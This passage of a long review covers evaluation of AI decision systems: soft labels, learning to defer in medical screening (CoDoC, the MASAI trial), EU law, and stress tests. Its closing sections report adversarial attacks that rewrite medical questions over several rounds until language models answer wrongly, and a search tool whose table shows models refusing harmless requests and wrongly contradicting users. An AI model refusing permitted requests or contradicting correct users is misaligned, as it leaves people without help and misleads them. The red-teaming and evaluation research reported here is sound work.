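The SigLIP students got slightly worse on the last two kinds, so the press release's claim that the models showed no loss in performance is wrong. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost no accuracy on such tests or lost some. Even on the natural photographs, the SigLIP student was right only 37 per cent of the time after AligNet, and a standard ImageNet classifier was right 15 per cent of the time. A hospital with a blurry scanner therefore has little reason to expect much help from this method.

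These tests measure accuracy, but a model can classify more unusual images correctly without getting better at detecting an image that fits none of its categories. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the approach, describes a suitable test. The model stores images of one category as normal, and the tester then shows it images from every category and measures how far each is from its nearest stored neighbours. A large distance should indicate an image from another category. A hospital could test a detector this way with X-rays that show rare implants, since better agreement on the odd-one-out task doesn't guarantee that the detector would flag them.

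### Labels that record people's doubts

AligNet changes a model after its main training. Developers can also include human uncertainty in the training data by using soft labels, which record how people's answers divide. If four people read a scrawled digit as 7 and two read it as 1, the usual label is "7", while the soft label is 67 per cent "7" and 33 per cent "1". A model trained on the soft label is penalised for giving "7" a probability of 99 per cent.

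Earlier studies found that soft labels improved accuracy. But asking several people about each image also corrects wrong labels, and this alone could explain the improvement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of correcting labels.

They recruited 480 people to relabel handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and artificial digits that a program made by blending two real ones. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. In one version of the soft labels, an "unsure" counts half as much as a "yes". If five people say only "7" and a sixth says "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1, the label is about 94 per cent "7" and 6 per cent "1".

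The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the majority's new answer, and on the soft labels. Comparing the original labels with the majority labels shows the effect of correction, while going from majority to soft labels shows the effect of recording doubt. The table gives the accuracy gains across the three networks in percentage points.

| Test digits | Corrected labels | Recorded doubt |
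|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, everyone agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, people differed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Artificial, everyone agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Artificial, people differed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels mattered most for artificial digits that everyone read the same way, because many of their original labels were wrong by human standards. People's majority answer differed from the original label for about 33 per cent of the artificial digits, but only 3 per cent of the handwritten ones. Recording doubt helped in every row, though several of the gains on handwritten digits are small compared with the variation between training runs.

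The effect on the networks' probabilities was larger. For handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the divergence between people's answers and the most accurate network's was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Where everyone agreed, the divergence was about 0.18 with all three types of label.

The better calibration that Pavlovic and colleagues describe is a closer match between a network's probabilities and people's answers. Training on soft labels aims at exactly this match, so some improvement was to be expected. A hospital would instead check calibration against confirmed diagnoses. Pavlovic and colleagues also warn against assuming the same results for medical images or large models.

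### Where people are wrong

The audit also shows that the ranking of the networks depends on whose answers count as correct. On artificial digits that people disagreed about, networks trained on the program's labels scored 77 to 88 per cent when those labels were the standard, while networks trained on soft labels scored 50 to 59 per cent. When people's majority answer was the standard, the networks trained on the program's labels scored 54 to 56 per cent, and those trained on soft labels scored 59 to 65 per cent.

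The correct label for a blended digit is perhaps just what people see. But a patient either has Covid-19 or doesn't, whatever the X-ray looks like. A model that agreed perfectly with radiologists would miss every infected patient whose lungs looked normal. Likewise, a lending model that matched the judgements of prejudiced loan officers would repeat their prejudice while seeming reasonable to them.

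Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, and that it may vary between cultures. People also don't always give the same answer twice. Developers must also decide which people a model should match. Members of the public can say whether a cat is more like a fox or a starfish, but a hospital would want radiologists to compare X-rays, and radiologists might group the images differently from other people.

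### Models that outperform experts

A more serious objection is that some models are better than the experts they would have to agree with. If a chess program played only the moves a grandmaster would choose, it would lose to the programs that now beat every grandmaster.

Agreement with experts limits how accurate a model can be. When a model and an expert give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ only because of the cases where they disagree. If experts are right 80 per cent of the time and a model agrees with them in 95 per cent of cases, its accuracy must be between 75 and 85 per cent. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would have to disagree with them in at least 15 per cent of cases, so a hospital choosing between the two by agreement alone would pick the less accurate model.

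Supporters can reply that a model's answers may differ from people's as long as it shares their grounds for a judgement and their degree of doubt. Suppose a detector finds a small nodule that a radiologist has missed. She can look again and change her mind if it points to the nodule, or dismiss the answer if it points to the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. Ilievski and colleagues similarly think that people and machines can usually work together if their conclusions match, but that when a model predicts one type of tumour and a doctor diagnoses another, they need shared concepts to find out why they disagree.

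This reply is convincing for grounds that people can recognise once somebody points them out. Testers can check for these grounds by altering a feature experts consider relevant, such as lung opacity, and one they consider irrelevant, such as the marker, and comparing the effects on the answer. AligNet doesn't remove the need for this check, because a model may represent images much as people do and still base a particular diagnosis on the marker.

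The reply is weaker when a model uses a real sign of disease that no expert can see, because insisting on human grounds would then mean giving up correct diagnoses. A hospital could still use such a model, but it would have to base that decision on the model's track record and stress tests. It would need more of both, since nobody could tell by looking whether the sign was a shortcut.

Matching people's doubt has a similar limit. If an image is too blurred to show the answer, a model should be as unsure as a radiologist. But suppose radiologists are evenly divided over 100 clear images, and a model can get 95 of them right. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a referral, accepting the model's answers would give a total penalty of 50. A model that had learned to copy the radiologists' doubt would refer all 100 images, for a total penalty of 100.

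## The view that people and machines should divide the decision

The penalty of 100 for referring those images did not include the radiologists' own mistakes. If each image shows either disease or no disease, and radiologists are evenly divided over it, about half of their answers are wrong. Fifty errors at a penalty of 10 each would add 500, bringing the total to 600. Supporters of dividing the work count these errors too, because the final decision matters to the patient, whoever makes it. They therefore ask whether the model, the people and the rule for assigning cases deserve trust as a whole.

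Even a weak model can be useful if cases are divided well between it and people. Suppose a hospital X-rays 400 outpatients, whose signs of disease are often faint, and 600 ward patients, whose tubes and implants confuse the model. The model correctly diagnoses 95 per cent of the outpatients and 60 per cent of the ward patients. A radiologist correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of the outpatients and 97 per cent of the ward patients.

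| Who reads the images | Errors on outpatients | Errors on ward patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| The radiologist | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| The model for outpatients, the radiologist for ward patients | 20 | 18 | 38 |

A hospital that judged the model by its overall accuracy would reject it, but giving the model the outpatients and the radiologist the ward patients cuts errors from the radiologist's 98 to 38. Reversing that assignment would produce 320 errors, more than either would make alone.

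### When to pass a case on

Deferral means passing a case from the model to a human decision-maker. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the problem of choosing the right cases "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the average loss of the whole system as

E[(1 − r(x)) × model's loss + r(x) × human's loss]

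where E is the average over all cases, and r(x) is 1 if the model passes case x on and 0 if it answers. Each case contributes separately to the average, so the average is lowest when every case goes to whichever side has the lower expected loss. Asking a person also has a cost, c. The model should therefore pass a case on when

human's expected loss + c < model's expected loss

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a similar cost for the human side, with a charge for each error and a fixed charge for asking. If an error costs C, and the model and the human have probabilities p and q of being right, the rule becomes

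C(1 − q) + c < C(1 − p), or q − p > c/C

With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a referral, the model should refer a case only if the person's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher than its own. If the person never makes mistakes, q is 1 and the model should answer whenever p is above 0.9, which is Chow's rule again. Madras and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty for referrals is the special case in which the human's loss is constant.

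Doctors are better at some cases than others, so a fixed confidence threshold can make a model defer to a doctor who would do worse, or answer when the doctor would do better. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, used by a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should then answer despite its low confidence. But if the doctor knows another illness well, the model should leave those cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

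For illustration, suppose doctors make the right decision for 85 per cent of all referred patients. The average loss from a referral is then 10 × 0.15 + 1 = 2.5, and the best fixed confidence threshold is 75 per cent.

| Case | Model right | Doctor right | Cost of accepting | Cost of referring | Fixed threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | 3 | 5 | Refer | Accept |
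| Illness the doctor knows well | 80% | 98% | 2 | 1.2 | Accept | Refer |

The fixed threshold gives the worse choice for both patients, with a total loss of 7 instead of 4.2, because it doesn't account for how good the doctor is at each illness. Better calibration wouldn't help, since the model's confidence is already accurate.

A developer could train the model first, then estimate p and q separately and compare them, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the model has to use one straight line to separate two kinds of case in two groups, and an expert already gets the larger group right. If the model is trained without taking the expert into account, the line is a compromise between the groups and probably fits neither well. Training that takes her into account can leave the larger group to her and fit the line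 well to the smaller one.

Their method adds "pass it on" to the model's possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer a probability s and passing it on a probability d, the loss for a training case is

−ln s − m ln d

where m is 1 if the expert was right about that case and 0 if she was wrong. At the best solution, d is q/(1 + q), and the probability for each ordinary answer is its true probability divided by 1 + q. For the melanoma, the model gives its best answer 0.70/1.60 = 0.44 and deferral 0.60/1.60 = 0.38, so it answers. For the other illness the figures are 0.80/1.98 = 0.40 and 0.98/1.98 = 0.49, so it passes the case on. This version charges nothing for asking, though Mozannar and Sontag say that such a cost is easy to add.

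To learn when to defer, the model needs records of people's decisions on cases with known answers. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling records from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. They also point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the doctor on fewer of that group's cases. Real records were hard to obtain, so they tested their method with simulated decision-makers.

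### CoDoC and the limits of deferral

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tests CoDoC, a deferral system, on real medical records. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2023. CoDoC works with a diagnostic model that the hospital can't alter, and it doesn't use the images. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, a clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis.

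CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score. It refers a new case to a clinician if the score falls where clinicians do better, typically in the middle of the range, and otherwise accepts the model's answer. It also smooths its estimates, because a hospital may have few confirmed cancers and a handful of cases could otherwise shift the boundaries substantially.

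The main test used the records of 25,856 women who had breast screening at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), sometimes with a third opinion. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer that the screening picked out, and specificity is the share of women without cancer that it cleared.

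| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading by radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first CoDoC setting, the programme would have found about three more cancers than double reading did and raised about 200 fewer false alarms. Radiologists would have made 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25 per cent fall in false alarms, but the fall calculated from the percentages in the table is about 20 per cent. The second setting would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count the second setting's specificity as no worse than that of double reading only because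 they allow a margin of 5 percentage points.

CoDoC also deferred more cases of women over 70 to radiologists, though it wasn't given the women's ages. The diagnostic model raised more false alarms than radiologists did for this age group. Deferring cases closed much of that gap, but CoDoC did not outperform the radiologists for these women.

Deferring to people can improve on a model only if the system can identify cases that they judge better than the model does. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from Dhaka, with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis. It increased specificity for three of them. For the two best, it gained almost nothing, even when they trained it on the test answers and let it defer cases in up to ten ranges of scores. A rule that used more than the score, such as the image itself, might have done better.

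Two other studies suggest that useful differences between people and models are fairly common. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (advanced scarring of the liver), while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by 74 to 92 per cent. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that accuracy in diagnosing a severe lung condition depended on who went first. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent when the model went first and passed uncertain cases to physicians, but 82.4 per cent when physicians went first and passed uncertain cases to the model. The model alone scored 84.7 per cent and physicians alone 80.8. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking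 is uncertain.

CoDoC's results come from simulations. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) states that the research used only historic data and did not take place in clinics. The radiologists had given their opinions during ordinary screening, when most images are easy to read. They might judge images differently if software sent them only the doubtful ones.

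### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work during real screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Software gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

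*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and made 44 per cent fewer readings. If each woman normally has two readings, this reduction means that about 88 per cent of those screened with AI support had only one.

The main risk of single reading is that one radiologist will miss a cancer that a second would have caught. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) addresses this risk in the trial's latest results by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according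 to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). These rates correspond to about 82 women with AI support and 93 without it.

The trial tested whether AI support was worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it was not. It didn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. A rough calculation from the two counts gives a 95 per cent range from about 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. ecancer's headline, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, is too strong because it concerns subgroups of these already small numbers.

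Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, while sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support. Most of that increase came from the extra cancers found at screening, and some of those might never have harmed the women. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give better evidence.

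MASAI is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it tested more than one change at once. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave radiologists decision support, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the readings.

The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule a single reader would have examined the mammograms for the other 55 per cent. A clinic that installs the newer version will divide its readings differently from the trial, so it should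 check its own results.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system should also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Oversight has to suit the risk and the context, so the Act doesn't generally require a person to review every output. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

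Article 15 of the Act requires accuracy, robustness and security throughout a system's life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against errors and manipulation, including adversarial examples where relevant. These duties apply to the AI system alone, so a hospital that wants to know how accurate its detector and radiologists are together will have to measure that itself.

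Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed their application, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

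Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An institution that uses health data in such a decision needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

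A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person takes the last step. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to confirm that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

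The two breast-screening systems may therefore need different legal grounds. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram. Most of the work CoDoC would save comes from letting the model decide about women whose mammograms nobody has read, and a European screening programme might need explicit consent or a specific law to allow that.

### The case against automating some decisions

Even a good division of work may not be enough when a system uses machine learning to predict somebody's future and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to such systems in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their objection covers a lender's model that predicts repayment, but not an X-ray detector, which detects an illness that the patient already has.

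Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. They argue that all eight share seven flaws, though much of their evidence is partial or circumstantial, often because developers disclose little:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A student may be likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, in which case extra teaching won't keep him.
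- The model may predict a poor substitute for what matters. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted their healthcare costs instead of their needs.
- The training data may come from elsewhere. Some American courts used a risk tool although violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in their area as in the tool's data, so they detained too many people.
- People's futures are hard to predict. The company Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a later study measured 0.63.
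- If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated model can't have the same rate of false alarms for both.
- Proper appeals are expensive and reduce the savings from automation. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no means of correcting the data.
- People adapt to the model, for example by filling a CV with words from the job advertisement.

Passing uncertain cases to a person doesn't remove most of these flaws. Suppose a court cares about crime but its model predicts re-arrest. A deferral rule would then compare the judge and the model by how well each predicts re-arrest, and could send cases to the wrong one. But Wang and colleagues accept that their criticism is weaker when a person treats the score as one factor among several.

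They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular use is justified. They would require a stronger justification for pre-trial detention, where a single institution has power over someone's freedom, than for holiday advertisements. They suggest alternatives such as simple published rules and lotteries among qualified applicants.

Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions should have to pass the same tests. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Narayanan, one of those colleagues, concedes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that traditional job interviews are not very effective either. A judge deciding on bail also has to predict the future, and learns of re-arrests more often than of undetected crimes. Wang and colleagues cite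 a study in which COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. This result counts against COMPAS, but it gives no reason to expect better predictions from people.

The reply is convincing about accuracy but less so about appeals. A defendant can question a judge's reasons more easily than a complex model's. A flawed tool can also repeat the same error in every court that uses it, while one judge's bias affects only that judge's cases. But human decisions have these advantages only where people give reasons and hear appeals.

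Wang and colleagues accept part of the reply. They say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative either shares its problems or causes other serious harm. To check this, an institution would have to compare the model with its staff, a simple rule and perhaps a lottery, using the same outcomes. A lender would also have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, to see how many repaid.

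## Whether stress tests predict failures in use

People who judge a model by its record and people who judge it by stress tests disagree about what evidence to collect before using it. The first group wants results from the hospital or bank where the model will be used. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that until better benchmarks exist, the only true evaluation is a test on data from the deployment itself. Their example is a model that detects one species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Distance, angle, background and the other animals present all vary, and no collection of test images covers every combination.

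Supporters of stress tests reply that while a hospital waits for its own results, its patients are harmed by any failures. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, which reports on the same article, includes a warning that people often notice a model's failure only after the failure has done extensive damage.

As a middle course, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that users try a model on their own labelled examples before installing it. To learn whether artificial changes add anything to such a trial, researchers have to measure the same models under both artificial and real changes and see whether the first results predict the second. A test might predict how far accuracy will fall, which of several models will do best, or whether a particular fault will appear, and it can be good at one of these and useless at another.

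### Old and new test images

The oldest evidence comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Although they didn't try to make the new images harder, models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models still ranked in roughly the same order, and the better ones usually led by more on the new images than on the old. The old scores therefore overstated accuracy on new images but were still a good guide to which model to choose.

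In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across many kinds of model, and also with satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. The exception for tissue slides matters for medicine, where a change of hospital is routine.

If the old score already predicts much of the new one, a stress test is useful only if it predicts something more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call this extra part effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*:

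ρ = A_new − β(A_old)

A_old and A_new are a model's accuracy on the old and new images, and β(A_old) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same A_old reach on the new images. If ordinary models that get 75 per cent of the old images right get 63 per cent of the new ones right, a model that scores 75 per cent on the old images and 67 per cent on the new ones has an effective robustness of 67 − 63 = 4 percentage points.

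Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that those that coped well with artificial changes often had little or no effective robustness on naturally different photographs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues got a more favourable result in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). Methods that helped with artificial blur also tended to help with naturally blurry photographs, but no method helped with every kind of real change. So a gain on one artificial change can carry over to its natural counterpart without making the model more robust in general.

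Later work has also made the straight-line pattern look less reassuring. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard collections of new images for groups that break the pattern. They found some, at times making up more than half of a collection, in which models that scored higher on the old images did worse. A hospital whose patients' images resemble one of these groups would choose the wrong model if it relied on the old scores.

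### Equal scores, different models

Old scores can't help in choosing between models that scored the same. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same design several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used at the start. The copies scored about equally on held-back data. But copies that graded retinal photographs differed much more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data, and copies that classified skin conditions performed differently on some skin types.

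A training procedure is underspecified if the data allow several rules that score equally well and nothing in the procedure decides between them. A small example shows how this can happen. Let y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. In the training data, a sign of disease x₁ and a quirk of the camera x₂ both always equal y. The model calculates

score = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

and answers "sick" if the score is above zero. Whatever w is, the score equals y for every training case, so every version of the model is right every time. The value of w depends on where training happened to start.

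Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, with which x₂ matches y only half the time. When x₁ and x₂ disagree, the one with the larger weight decides the answer. A copy with w = 0.6 is still right every time, while a copy with w = 0.4 is right for only half the patients. No test on the original data could have told these copies apart, but a tester who reversed x₂ and left x₁ alone would have seen the difference.

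This is the strongest theoretical argument for stress tests, because it describes a fault that no record from the old conditions, however long, can reveal. It also means testers have to examine the copy the hospital will use, because a result for another copy of the same design may not apply.

### What happened outside the laboratory

Google developed a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Thai nurses had been sending such photographs to specialists elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics. They found that the system's threshold for image quality conflicted with working conditions in clinics with few resources. Google had trained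 the system on high-quality images, according to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020).

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), by the study's lead researcher, reports that lighting varied between clinics and that some photographs had blurs or dark areas. The system marked some of these images "ungradable", and the study's rules required those patients to be referred to an ophthalmologist. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The team changed the rules so that eye specialists first reviewed the ungradable image and the patient's records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey and a day off work.

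The system seems to have been accurate when it gave an answer. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 per cent, but that figure includes referrals for poor eyesight and ungradable images as well as for eye disease.

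The trouble in the clinics therefore arose mainly because testing hadn't covered the conditions there. A stress test could easily have predicted it, since Google had designed the system to reject poor images, but only if the testers had known how dark the rooms were and how quickly the nurses worked. *AI in the "Real World"* argues that developers should have studied the clinics' routines before installing the system.

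O'Shea-Wheller and Murray describe a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife-camera photographs from 18 American studies. It was about 97 per cent accurate on photographs like those it was trained on. On other collections, its accuracy ranged from 36 to 91 per cent, according to the original study by Tabak and colleagues (2020). Users could not tell from the size or variety of the training data where in that range their own results would fall.

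O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also mention a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when researchers checked their results by hand. Their opinion article collects striking cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Most of its examples also concern ordinary test scores, so they are evidence against deliberate stress tests only if those tests have the same faults.

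### Credit models in volatile markets

In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) asks whether a lending model becomes easier to attack when markets are volatile. She used the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, to sort American consumer loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and volatile periods. She trained a separate model on each group and attacked each model with projected gradient descent on 2,000 test loans.

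| Result | Calm model, before and after the attack | Volatile model, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.000 → 0.955 | 1.000 → 0.912 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% → 59.4% | 99.7% → 61.6% |
| Expected loss per loan | $157 → $491 | $162 → $482 |

Baviskar bases the claim that stress nearly doubles the damage on AUC, which fell almost twice as far in the volatile model as in the calm one. But the calm model's accuracy fell slightly further, and its expected loss rose more.

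The paper's figures are also open to doubt. No lender can predict defaults perfectly, so an AUC of 1.000 suggests that the data included something recorded after the borrower had defaulted. One set of results is arithmetically impossible as described. In the calm test set, 348 of the 2,000 borrowers defaulted. A lender that flags the riskiest 10 per cent flags 200 loans, so it must miss at least 148 of the 348 defaults, or 43 per cent, but the paper reports 2.9 per cent.

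This study is weak evidence that a model's robustness varies with the economy. Even if its numbers were right, they would come from simulated attacks on old loans, and its two models were trained on different numbers of loans. The idea is still worth testing, because a bank that tests its model only when the economy is stable would miss any such effect.

### Medical questions with something changed

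Much recent stress testing concerns language models, often in medicine. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 expert-checked questions covering fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation, and robustness to changes such as misspellings and everyday wording. The researchers tested 16 models, including general and medical ones, and all of them did worse on MedGuard than on conventional tests of medical knowledge.

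For the fairness questions, the researchers changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and asked the models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, presumably out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the MedGuard questions and did better on average than the four models selected for comparison. Telling the models to behave safely made little consistent difference.

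Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used a much harsher procedure. They first tested 16 models, including o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4-Scout and MedGemma, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The median score was 86 per cent. When they told the models that more than one option could be correct, the median fell to 80 per cent. Four models stayed above 90 per cent, but three others dropped by more than 35 per cent.

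The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had a second AI system alter them for up to five rounds to try to produce an error. It could reverse the question, negate an answer, add wrong options, add a distracting story, plant a misleading cue or insert a physiologically impossible detail. After each reply, it chose its next change. About 94 per cent of the correct answers became wrong. Even for o4-mini, the most robust model, 69 per cent did.

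These figures are worst cases, like robust accuracy under an image attack. Combining the median score of 80 per cent with the 94 per cent failure rate leaves a robust accuracy of roughly 5 per cent. But a patient doesn't normally spend five rounds trying to make a chatbot fail. If each round had the same independent chance q of spoiling an answer, then

1 − (1 − q)⁵ = 0.94

gives q ≈ 0.43. For o4-mini the same calculation gives about 0.21. Real rounds aren't independent, and most models failed within three, so this is only a rough guide to how much the repetition adds. Even a one-in-five chance of failing after a single hostile change is a lot for a medical adviser, but it is a very different number from 69 per cent.

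The effect of a change can also be hard to predict. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* summarises a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that wrapped false medical claims in various kinds of bad argument. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. A tester who tried only one kind could have wrongly assumed that the others had the same effect.

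*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly checking whether laboratory tests predict results with real users. In this randomised study, members of the public used language models to work out what to do about a medical problem. The chatbots identified the problem with 95 per cent accuracy when tested on their own, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When volunteers used them, the results were worse than with a Google search. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict the failures that occurred with real people.

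### Searching for misplaced habits

Some faults come from the last stage of training, in which developers teach a language model to behave as an assistant. Developers combine many sets of examples, each with its own purpose, and the model may learn to connect a behaviour with an accidental feature of the examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

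SURF, a search tool they built to find such cases, combines up to five features, such as a topic or a style of wording, into a prompt. Another model scores the reply from 0 to 100 for the target fault. Features that appear in high-scoring prompts become more likely to be used in the next round. The table shows how many of the 75 results from each search really contained the fault.

| Model | Refuses a harmless request | Wrongly contradicts the user | Ignores other needs, such as distress |
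|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% |

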